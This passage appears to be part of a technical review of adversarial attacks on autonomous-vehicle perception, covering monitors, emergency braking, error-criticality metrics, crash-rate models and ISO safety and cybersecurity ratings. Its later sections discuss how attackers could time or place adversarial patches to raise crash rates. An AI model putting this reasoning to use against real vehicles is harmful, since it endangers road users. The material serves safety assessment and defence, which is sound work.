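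The LiDAR check can miss some move-in attacks. It works best when an object appears farther away than it is. If the object appears nearer, its box may still cover part of the real object. Buerkle and colleagues accept this weakness because a vehicle will drive more cautiously when an object appears close, and they do not count false objects as critical to safety either. But a monitor designed on these assumptions may miss the hazard that a move-in attack creates. The check also offers little protection against an attack on the LiDAR it relies on.

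The motion check's false alarm rate in simulation was below 0.5%. If that limit applied to every object in every update, 30 objects updated ten times a second could produce up to 1.5 false alarms a second. The vehicle would then need to wait for repeated alarms before responding, which would use up some of the time the fast check saved.

In newer work, Xu, Deng and Zhang extend this approach to other attacks. They compare a robotic vehicle's physical state with the state its software estimates, and report detecting 99.5% of attacks, including attempts to hide obstacles.

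### Emergency braking and human drivers

Cars with driver assistance have two further safeguards, automatic emergency braking and the driver. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested both with OpenPilot, a commercial system whose code is public. In a simulator, a car travelling at 80 km/h approached slower vehicles. The researchers imitated a patch on the vehicle ahead by adding 10 to 38 metres to its reported distance. In other runs, they imitated a patch on the road that disturbed the steering, or both patches at once.

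With no safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination of safeguards prevented. The driver reacted after 2.5 seconds, and the *command check* blocked acceleration and braking commands outside set limits.

| Safeguards | False distance | False distance and steering |
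|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 38% |
| Driver, command check, emergency braking with false data | 51% | 50% |
| Driver, command check, emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency braking alone, with false data | 19% | 26% |
| Emergency braking alone, with its own sensor | 100% | 42% |

Emergency braking prevented every accident from false distances when it had an independent sensor, but only 19% of them when it used the same false data as the rest of the system. For example, if a car is 18 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 9 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds, which calls for full braking at 80 km/h. If false data puts the gap at 56 metres, the system calculates 6.2 seconds and does not brake. An assessment should therefore find out where the emergency brake gets its data, and check that the brake stays active, since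 some cars disable it while driver assistance is on.

Adding safeguards can make the outcome worse, as it did under the combined attack. The driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. That rate fell to 38% when the command check was added, then rose to 50–52% when emergency braking was added as well. Chen and colleagues blame the worse outcome on emergency braking, which took priority over the driver's steering, but this does not fit well with the rise from 38%. The cause of the initial drop is unclear, because the same check did no harm when only the distance was false.

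One safeguard was a trained neural network that took over when its output differed from OpenPilot's. Under the distance attack, it prevented nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but in 66% of runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. A count of frontal collisions alone would have missed these failures.

Chen and colleagues then varied the driver's reaction time, with no other safeguards active:

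| Reaction time | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

Simulated drivers who reacted faster generally did better, although each figure comes from 120 runs, so differences of a few points could be chance. Even a driver who reacted in one second prevented only about half of the accidents from false distances. One likely reason is that the simulated driver's reaction time started only after a fixed cue, such as a collision warning or a gap shorter than one vehicle length, and false data can delay the warning. A real driver might notice the danger sooner or might not be watching.

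### What should the vehicle do after an alarm?

Most of these checks only raise an alarm and don't determine how the vehicle responds. If the vehicle makes an emergency stop after every alarm, an attacker can cause the stop intended in a move-in attack just by triggering the alarm, without creating a convincing false obstacle. If the vehicle ignores every suspicious object, a false alarm about a real pedestrian could be fatal. Man and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the anomaly to the planner instead of making it ignore the object.

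| Response to an alarm | If the object is real | If the object is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the object | likely collision | no disruption |
| Emergency stop | stops if enough distance remains | risk of a rear-end crash |
| Slow gently and keep checking | keeps room to stop | small loss of speed |
| Hand control to a driver | depends on the driver's reaction | driver can cancel the braking |

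Slowing gently often works best when the object is still far away. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h raises an alarm about an object 60 metres ahead. Slowing to 40 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds and cuts the stopping distance from 23 to 16 metres. The car then has 3.8 seconds from the alarm before it must brake hard, instead of 2.7, which gives it about one more second to check whether the object is real. If it isn't, a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds will have come only about 4 metres closer.

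Muller and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar sequence, in which the vehicle drives more cautiously after one alarm and hands over to a human after several in a row. The alarm must come early for the handover to work, because a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 51 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over. Buerkle and colleagues propose that the planner assume the worst plausible value for anything the monitor flags as doubtful, such as an object's speed. This is safe for a hidden or misplaced obstacle, but doing it for every flagged value would bring back the unneeded stops.

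If the object first appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car is already past its last braking point and can't use any of the gentler responses. It has to brake hard at once, then release the brakes as soon as its checks can rule the object out.

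## Which perception errors matter most, and how often would they cause a crash?

Even a good detector makes thousands of errors, and most are harmless. The usual accuracy scores do not show which ones are dangerous. *Recall*, for example, is the share of real objects that a detector finds. If a detector misses one of ten cars, its recall is 90%, whether the missed car is parked 50 metres away in another lane or 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to argue for measures based on an error's consequences. Average precision has the same weakness, because it combines recall with *precision*, the share of reported objects that exist.

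### When is an object too close?

One way to find the dangerous errors is to define a safe distance and check which errors hide a violation of it. The most common definition comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For one car following another, the rule is:

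safe distance = v₁ × t + ½ × a × t² + (v₁ + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2 × b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front and t the reaction time of the car behind. The rule assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the car behind accelerates at a during the reaction time and then brakes at only b₁, while the car in front brakes at b₂, the hardest braking anyone should expect. The first two terms are the distance the car behind travels before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front, which reduces the gap needed. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

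Consider two cars travelling at 50 km/h, one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance between them is about 14 metres. If the front car is stationary, the safe distance rises to about 26 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values. A higher b₂ is more cautious, but if b₂ were unlimited, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

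Oboril and colleagues turn the rule into a test. A missed object or a distance error is relevant if:

true distance < safe distance < perceived distance

An object that perception misses completely counts as infinitely far away. With a safe distance of 14 metres, the test gives these results:

| True distance | Perceived distance | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12 m | no, the car still registers as too close |
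| 10 m | 16 m | yes |
| 10 m | missed | yes |
| 20 m | missed | no, unless the gap shrinks below 14 m |

Reversing the inequality gives a test for errors that cause unneeded braking, in which the perceived distance is below the safe distance but the true distance is above it.

The formula covers only objects in the same lane, so a sideways error can matter more than its size suggests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. A position error of 5 metres is only about 3% of the distance, but it can determine whether the stopped vehicle is placed in the lane, which requires braking at 3 m/s² or more, or beside the road, which requires no hard braking. They therefore measure sideways position in lane widths. A move-out attack on a car 10 metres ahead has the same effect on the relevance test as failing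 to detect the car.

### How hard would the car have to brake?

The RSS test gives only a yes or no. Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how much braking an error would call for:

required braking = (Δv)² ÷ (2 × (R − Δv × t))

Δv is the closing speed, t is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds, and R is the range to the object, not the tracker's reserved age. Suppose a car travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) detects a false standing object 25 metres ahead. It covers 2.4 metres before it brakes. To stop in the remaining 22.6 metres, it must decelerate at 8² ÷ (2 × 22.6), or about 1.4 m/s², which is gentle.

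Kaul and colleagues measure R to the object's centre, which makes the result too low at short range. If R also starts at the centre of the ego vehicle, two cars 4.5 metres long touch when R is still 4.5 metres. Subtracting that length changes the results as follows:

| Range R | Required braking | With car lengths subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.7 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| 25 m | 1.4 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
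| 15 m | 2.5 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 4.2 m/s² | 10.3 m/s² |

For a false object, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average required braking by the time the object persists, and call the result *False Speed Reduction*. In one recording, a false object stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the accumulated speed loss was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

For a missed object, the measure is the highest braking required at any moment of the miss, called the *Maximum Deceleration Rate*. The calculation allows for the object's own acceleration and caps the result at 10 m/s², roughly the limit of a car's brakes. A third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. In one scene, the braking required for a missed car directly ahead reached the cap, although a gentle lane change at 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the car. The steering calculation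 does not account for whether the next lane is free.

The accumulated speed loss is a calculated total, not a speed that any car actually lost, and its highest value was 200 m/s (720 km/h). Such values are possible because the car in a recording never responds, so the formula keeps adding braking that a real car would already have completed.

False Speed Reduction also gives long, gentle braking a higher score than short, hard braking. One false object that required braking at 1.5 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. The short, hard braking is probably more dangerous to a driver behind, because the car in front loses almost 10 m/s in the 1.5 seconds before that driver reacts, compared with about 2 m/s during the gentle braking. The measure therefore reflects disruption better than it reflects the risk of a rear-end crash.

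#### Most errors scored low

Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to three perception systems on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and sorted the errors into four classes. They counted a missed object as critical when peak braking reached 4 m/s², and a false object as critical when accumulated speed loss reached 2.5 m/s. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds.

The measures also change how the systems compare. These are the results for cars on nuScenes:

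| System | Missed cars | Sum of peak braking | False cars | Sum of speed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 m/s² | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 m/s² | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 m/s² | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint reported more false cars than AB3DMOT, but its false cars would have required a third less braking in total because they did not last as long. BEVFusion, the only one of the three that also uses cameras, was by far the best on false cars but the worst on missed ones. This ranking does not hold in general. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint swapped places on Argoverse 2, and a different confidence threshold for accepting detections would change all the counts.

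Probably far fewer misses are dangerous than receive critical scores. Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether the two vehicles could collide within five seconds if both moved freely, regardless of lanes. This check kept 98% of misses. About 90% of the missed cars with critical scores on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check kept only 2% of misses, but it could exclude misses that lead to a collision after a vehicle changes direction. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors that merit a closer look, not for certifying a vehicle.

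The measures have a more basic gap for move-in and move-out attacks, because Kaul and colleagues count a detection as correct if its centre is within 2 metres of the real object's. A car reported 1.5 metres closer to the lane than it really is therefore counts as correct, even if the planner brakes for it. A shift of 2.1 metres counts as both a missed car and a false one. The camouflage that Ju and colleagues designed moved bounding boxes by about half a metre on average and often caused hard braking in their tests, but the measures would not count this as an error.

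### Other ways to rank errors

The simplest alternative is to use a fixed distance. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, gives the example of grouping together all misses within 20 metres. This rule ignores speed, although in the earlier examples 20 metres was enough to stop from 30 km/h but not from 80 km/h. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights objects more finely by giving each a criticality score, which depends partly on distance and is used to calculate precision and recall.

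Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, also consider who would be hurt. They predict where each object will be over the car's braking time plus 10%. If an undetected object comes closer than the RSS distance, they estimate the impact speed and multiply the detector's score for that frame by 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for a likely death.

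In one scene, a detector reported only real objects, so its precision was 100%, but it found only five of nine objects, a recall of 56%. Its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist in danger of being hit. Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in this recording to create the danger. In a simulated rural scene, another detector found only 14% of objects but scored 0.79 out of 1, because the object it kept missing was too far away to matter. The factor applies only to missed objects, so a false obstacle lowers the score no more than any other false detection does.

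*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) defines an object as relevant if, in the worst case, it could limit what the car can safely do. This includes a vehicle close behind, because German traffic law forbids impeding it by braking without a reason. The approach is therefore useful for assessing false obstacles, which can cause such braking. However, it does not rank the relevant objects, and because it assumes the worst case, it will include many that never cause trouble.

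#### Measuring the change in the plan

Planner-based measures compare what the car would do with the true objects and with the detected ones. The best known is the *planning KL-divergence* (PKL) from *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). A neural network predicts where the car will probably be at each moment over the next few seconds, first from the true objects and then from the detected ones. PKL adds up the differences between the two predictions:

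difference = sum over all positions of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of a position given the true objects, and Q its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose there are only two possible positions, stopped and still driving. A pedestrian is in the lane, so P is 90% for stopped and 10% for driving. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities reverse, the difference is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.8. If the lane is empty and a false pedestrian makes the car stop, the probabilities reverse the other way and the difference is the same. In this example, PKL gives the same score to an unneeded stop and to hitting a pedestrian. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out the underlying assumption that the harm from an error grows with the change in the planned path, and proposes using planners that assign explicit values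 to outcomes.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL correlated somewhat with average precision, but the two responded differently to dense traffic, higher speeds, curves and intersections.

Some evidence also favours the ordinary scores. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detectors' scores with how well a simulated car drove with each detector. A planner-based measure correlated at 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but scores based on average precision correlated more strongly. The study used a single planner, and another might depend on different details.

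This finding is consistent with the examples of harmless and dangerous misses. In ordinary driving, a detector that misses fewer cars overall usually makes fewer dangerous misses too, so average accuracy is a reasonable way to compare detectors. That relationship no longer holds under attack, because an attack can make a detector miss one particular car while hardly changing its average accuracy.

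#### Measuring the added risk

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a measure that a car could calculate while driving. Suppose a radar detects a car ahead, the camera does not, and the software discards the radar's report. A monitor notices the conflict and constructs an alternative scene that includes the car. It then calculates:

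relative risk = probability that the alternative scene is dangerous, given that the perceived scene is not

The software predicts many possible futures for each scene and gives each one a risk score, based for example on the time to collision. The threshold for "dangerous" is the score that 99% of futures in the perceived scene stay below. If only 5% of futures in the alternative scene stay below it, the relative risk is at least 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or 95%, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the missed car is parked well clear of the path and 98% of futures stay below the threshold, the minimum is 1%, and there is no alarm. (The full method also allows for the limited number of predicted futures.)

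The minimum holds no matter how the risks in the two scenes depend on each other. Antonante and colleagues derive it using a *copula*, a function that describes how two uncertain quantities vary together. They need one because the two scenes are mostly the same and so cannot be independent.

The method was tested on 100 simulated scenarios with inserted errors, and 24 of the scenarios ended in a collision. It raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and in 5 of the other 76. Two simpler methods detected about as many collisions, but roughly three-quarters of their alarms were false. The new method's first alarm came a mean of 4.7 seconds and a median of 3.0 seconds before the collision. Each calculation took about 0.3 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time.

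These results assume that the monitor has already identified the error. Antonante and colleagues built the alternative scenes from objects' true positions, with a little noise added. During an attack, the car would have to build them from whatever data its unaffected sensors provide.

| Approach | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volk and colleagues | likely injury from a missed object | little weight on false obstacles |
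| Mori and colleagues | whether an object could limit safe actions | no ranking, and very cautious |
| PKL | change in the planned path | ignores whether the change is harmful |
| Antonante and colleagues | added danger to the planned path | needs a correct alternative scene |

### From errors to crashes per hour

None of these measures shows how often a vehicle would crash. Counting crashes on the road takes a very long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and argue that society will expect automated vehicles to be a thousand times safer. Testing whether a vehicle meets that standard would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the driving software would restart the count. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that distance.

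Oboril and colleagues therefore estimate the crash rate from two quantities that are easier to measure:

crash rate = error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

A situation is dangerous if an error in it would cause a collision. The model calculates the crash rate separately for errors that overstate the risk and errors that understate it, then adds the two. The calculation can also be split by road type and speed. The inverse of the crash rate is the mean time between failures, or the average time between crashes.

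Their example covers missed vehicles on German motorways, using drone recordings of traffic. They treat a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is slowing down, or if the time to collision is less than 5 seconds:

| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 0.014 |
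| Total | 100% | | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five (0.199) would therefore coincide with a dangerous situation. The paper at one point gives this total as 0.176, but that is the value for the middle speed range alone. Its later calculations of acceptable error rates agree with 0.199.

Human drivers on German motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To match that, the perception system could have at most one severe miss about every 26,000 hours (130,000 × 0.199).

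Oboril and colleagues then measured a real detector, PointPillars, on 1.4 hours of LiDAR recordings. They found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total, or 12.1 frames per hour. The paper mistakenly gives this rate as per second. Multiplying the hourly rate by 0.199 gives 2.4 crashes per hour, or about one every 25 minutes.

This is not the crash rate of an automated car. The academic detector used only one type of sensor, and Oboril and colleagues assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. They also combined motorway traffic data with perception data from a different dataset, because no large enough motorway dataset was public. The estimate is based on only three misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 6 misses per hour.

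#### Why duration matters

The calculation counts every frame of a miss as a separate error, so three misses become 17 errors. Counting each miss once gives 2.1 errors per hour and an estimated crash every 2.3 hours instead of every 25 minutes. Counting frames also makes the result depend on the frame rate. The recordings had 5 frames per second. At 30 frames per second, the same three misses would fill about 102 frames, and the estimated crash rate would be six times as high.

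Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for how long a miss lasts. In their example, one miss of 500 frames has the same effect on the error rate as 100 misses of 5 frames each. A tracker could keep tracking an object through many of the short misses, but the long one could easily last longer than the critical window.

A better model would count only runs of misses long enough to cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with a tracker that loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses. Another 5 misses lead to a crash, so the model would count runs of 14.

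The probability of such a run depends heavily on whether misses cluster. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) treats frames as independent, a common simplification. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, independently, the chance that it misses the object in any given 14 consecutive frames is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. If the overall rate is still 10% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%. Real misses tend to come in runs, so assuming independence can greatly underestimate the probability even without an attacker.

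### Why the multiplication fails under attack

Multiplying the error rate by the probability of a dangerous situation is correct only if the two are independent, meaning that errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than at other times. The formula that always holds is:

crash rate = error rate × probability that the situation is dangerous when the error occurs

For a random fault, the last term may be close to the average for all driving. An attacker can raise it by waiting for the right moment. RoboTack's timed attacks met its crash criterion about ten times as often as random ones.

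Suppose severe errors occur once in 10,000 hours. For missed obstacles, take a dangerous situation 20% of the time, as on the German motorways. For false obstacles, assume that another vehicle follows too closely to stop 1% of the time. An attacker causes errors equally often, but 90% of them fall in dangerous situations:

| Error | Crash interval, random errors | Crash interval, chosen moments | Increase |
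|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle | 50,000 hours | 11,000 hours | 4.5 times |
| False obstacle | 1,000,000 hours | 11,000 hours | 90 times |

The multiplication understates the risk more when the dangerous situation is rarer, so it is least reliable for false obstacles, which seldom appear when another vehicle is following closely. Oboril and colleagues left false obstacles out of their motorway example for this reason, which justifies ignoring random false alarms but not deliberate ones.

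An attacker who cannot time an attack may still be able to choose its location. A printed pattern affects whichever vehicle passes, so the relevant probability is how often traffic at that spot is dangerous, not the average for all roads. If vehicles there follow too closely 30% of the time instead of 1%, the crash rate from false obstacles is 30 times as high. Errors that recur at one spot also violate the model's assumption that each error is a separate random event.

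#### What could replace it

One option is to keep the model and add a factor for dependence:

crash rate = c × error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

When c is 1, the two are independent. In the example above, c is 4.5 for missed obstacles and 90 for false ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar factor to bound the chance that several sensors fail together. In their design, three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each one misses a danger with probability p, the chance that the majority misses it is at most 3 × c × p². If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, that chance is at most 3 in 10 billion.

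They argue that c should stay small because different sensors have different weaknesses. This is plausible for bad weather but not for an object designed to be invisible to both camera and LiDAR. If two subsystems always fail together, the majority misses a danger about once in 100,000 cases, more than 30,000 times as often as it would if the subsystems failed independently.

A second option is to follow an attack through its stages, with each probability conditional on the stages before it:

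crash rate = encounters with an attack per hour × probability that the error lasts through the critical window × probability that the situation is then dangerous × probability that nothing else prevents the crash

If the three probabilities are 50%, 90% and 60%, 27% of encounters lead to a crash. Closed-loop tests can estimate these probabilities if testers time or place the attack as a capable attacker would. Nobody knows how often vehicles will encounter attacks, so the crash probability per encounter is more informative than an hourly crash rate, which would depend on a guess about that frequency.

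Without such tests, an assessor can assume that every error occurs in a dangerous situation. In the motorway example, this makes the estimated crash rate five times as high, a modest increase that avoids having to predict the attacker's timing. For false obstacles, where another vehicle is following closely 1% of the time, the estimate becomes 100 times as high, so it is much more useful to measure how well an attacker could time the error.

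## What does a formal risk assessment of these failures include?

A formal risk assessment records which failures could hurt someone, how serious each one is, and what the manufacturer will do about it. For a perception error, the method depends on the cause. Suppose a driverless car's software reports a parked car in the middle of the lane. The cause could be a failing memory chip, a reflection that the detector was never able to handle, or a pattern that somebody put on the parked car. The planner receives the same false box each time, but three different standards apply:

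| Cause | Standard | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in electronics or software | ISO 26262 | hazard analysis and risk assessment |
| A limit of a system that works as designed | ISO 21448 | safety of the intended functionality |
| A deliberate attack | ISO/SAE 21434 | threat analysis and risk assessment |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), part of ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning behaviour but not a system's normal performance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, excludes both the faults that ISO 26262 covers and cybersecurity threats. A pattern that fools a detector that is working as designed therefore formally falls under only the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The other two analyses are still useful, because ISO 26262 provides the scale for rating injuries and an ISO 21448 analysis can reveal the weakness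 that the attacker exploits.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates *hazardous events*, each of which combines a hazard with a driving situation. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding road. Each event receives three ratings:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). S1 means light or moderate injuries, and S2 means severe injuries that people will probably survive.
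- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and describes how common the driving situation is. E2 means less than 1% of driving time, E3 means 1–10%, and E4 means more than 10% or almost every trip.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the driver or other people can still avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% of them could.

Together, the ratings determine the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the function. The standard uses a table, but if no rating is zero, a sum gives the same result:

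S + E + C = 7 for ASIL A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D

ASIL D is the strictest level. If a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability ratings add up to less than 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Two functions at the same level can have very different crash rates, because an ASIL is not a crash probability.

### Triggering conditions

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for *functional insufficiencies*, such as a detector that reports the wrong position for shiny vehicles. They also look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun on a polished van, that cause these insufficiencies to produce dangerous behaviour. They then decide whether the vehicle's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to a driver.

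The standard requires a criterion for how much risk may remain. The limit Oboril and colleagues derived for motorways, one severe miss in about 26,000 hours, could serve as that criterion. The manufacturer has to evaluate the remaining risk from both known dangerous scenarios and unidentified ones. A list of scenarios can't cover the unidentified ones, so researchers have added other methods. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes work that uses Bayesian networks, which link causes and failures by probabilities, and work that derives safety requirements from how the parts of a system interact.

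### From damage scenario to attack path

Under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), assessors start from the harm and work back to the attacker. A *damage scenario* is a harmful consequence for a road user. A *threat scenario* is what could cause it, such as the object list losing its integrity. An *attack path* is the set of deliberate actions that brings about the threat scenario. Assessors rate the *impact* of the damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, using criteria derived from ISO 26262, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains. They also rate the *attack feasibility*, which is how easy the attack path is to carry out, from very low to high. They then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

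The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare its three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for what the attacker needs:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
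| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The simplest of the three methods considers only how the attacker reaches the system. Network access gives a high rating, adjacent access medium, local access low and physical access very low. Breier and Hou criticise this method for attacks on a vehicle's control units, because it gives an unprotected unit the same rating as a well-protected one. The method suits perception attacks even less. A pattern on another car uses no network and never touches the target vehicle, so one assessor might call the access physical and another adjacent. If the impact is severe, the standard's example matrix would give a risk of 2 for physical access and 4 for adjacent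 access.

### One move-in and one move-out case

The following table applies all three standards to a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h. In the move-in case, a pattern makes a parked car appear to enter the lane while another car follows 10 metres behind. In the move-out case, a pattern makes a stationary car in the lane appear to be at the kerb. The ratings are illustrative, and those for ISO 26262 assume that a fault produced the same error.

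| Standard | Step | Move-in | Move-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Severity | S2: rear-end crash at a closing speed of about 43 km/h | S3: impact at up to 50 km/h, perhaps with people standing by the stopped car |
| ISO 26262 | Exposure | E3: close following takes up an assumed 1–10% of driving time | E4: a city car meets stationary vehicles on almost every trip |
| ISO 26262 | Controllability | C3: no driver on board, and the follower has too little room | C3: no driver on board, and the stationary car can't get out of the way |
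| ISO 26262 | Result | ASIL B | ASIL D |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiency | the detector misjudges sideways position, and the tracker turns the error into speed | the same |
| ISO 21448 | Trigger without an attacker | an advertisement or reflection on a parked van | a load or a partly hidden rear that distorts the box |
| ISO 21448 | What tests must show | how often this causes hard braking | how often this delays braking too long |
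| ISO/SAE 21434 | Damage scenario | the follower hits the driverless car | the driverless car hits the stationary car |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat scenario | the object list places a car in the lane that is beside it | the object list places a car beside the lane that is in it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attack path | adapt a published pattern to this detector and show it on a parked car | the same, but on a car stopped in the lane, with an error that outlasts the chance to brake |
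| ISO/SAE 21434 | Impact | major, matching S2 | severe, matching S3 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Feasibility | medium (18 points) | low (21 points) |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Risk value | 3 | 3 |

Both feasibility totals include 4 points for up to a month of work, 6 for an expert, 7 for confidential software and none for equipment. The window of opportunity adds 1 point for the move-in attack, because a parked car is available all day, and 4 for the move-out attack, because few cars stay stopped in a traffic lane for long.

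The two cases differ by two levels under ISO 26262 but have the same risk value under ISO/SAE 21434, because the move-out attack would do more harm but is harder to carry out.

### Which ratings are most disputable?

Feasibility is the least stable rating, because it depends on who the attacker is and what others have already published. The next table changes only the attacker:

| Attacker | Move-in | Move-out |
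|---|---|---|
| Expert who develops the method over six months, confidential software | 31 points, very low, risk 1 | 34 points, very low, risk 2 |
| Expert who adapts a published method in a month, confidential software | 18 points, medium, risk 3 | 21 points, low, risk 3 |
| The same expert, but the software is public | 11 points, high, risk 4 | 14 points, medium, risk 4 |
| Proficient person who copies a ready-made pattern within a week | 5 points, high, risk 4 | 8 points, high, risk 5 |

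The vehicle is equally vulnerable in the first two rows and in the last, but the risk value rises from 1 to 4 or from 2 to 5. Breier and Hou found a similar spread in their field, where one example attack on a control unit scored 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for someone who repeated it after publication. They recommend basing the rating on the later attacker, since vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade.

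Exposure is the least certain rating in the move-in case. The example in the previous section assumed that another vehicle follows too closely 1% of the time, which is the boundary between E2 and E3. In dense city traffic, the share could exceed 10%. Exposure alone could therefore put the case anywhere from ASIL A to ASIL C. If the follower is a motorcyclist, S3 is easier to justify, which would raise the result in dense traffic to ASIL D.

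Severity is more open to dispute in the move-out case. When two cars of equal mass collide at 50 km/h, each changes speed by about 25 km/h, hardly more than the 22 km/h in the rear-end crash. If nobody is standing outside the cars, an assessor could defend S2, which lowers the result to ASIL C. The impact speed also depends on how long the error lasts, and is about 21 km/h if the error delays braking by only 0.2 seconds at the last possible moment.

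Controllability depends on the level of automation. If an attentive driver can usually intervene, the rating would change from C3 to C2, and the results would fall to ASIL A and ASIL C.

#### Would a cardboard box do the same?

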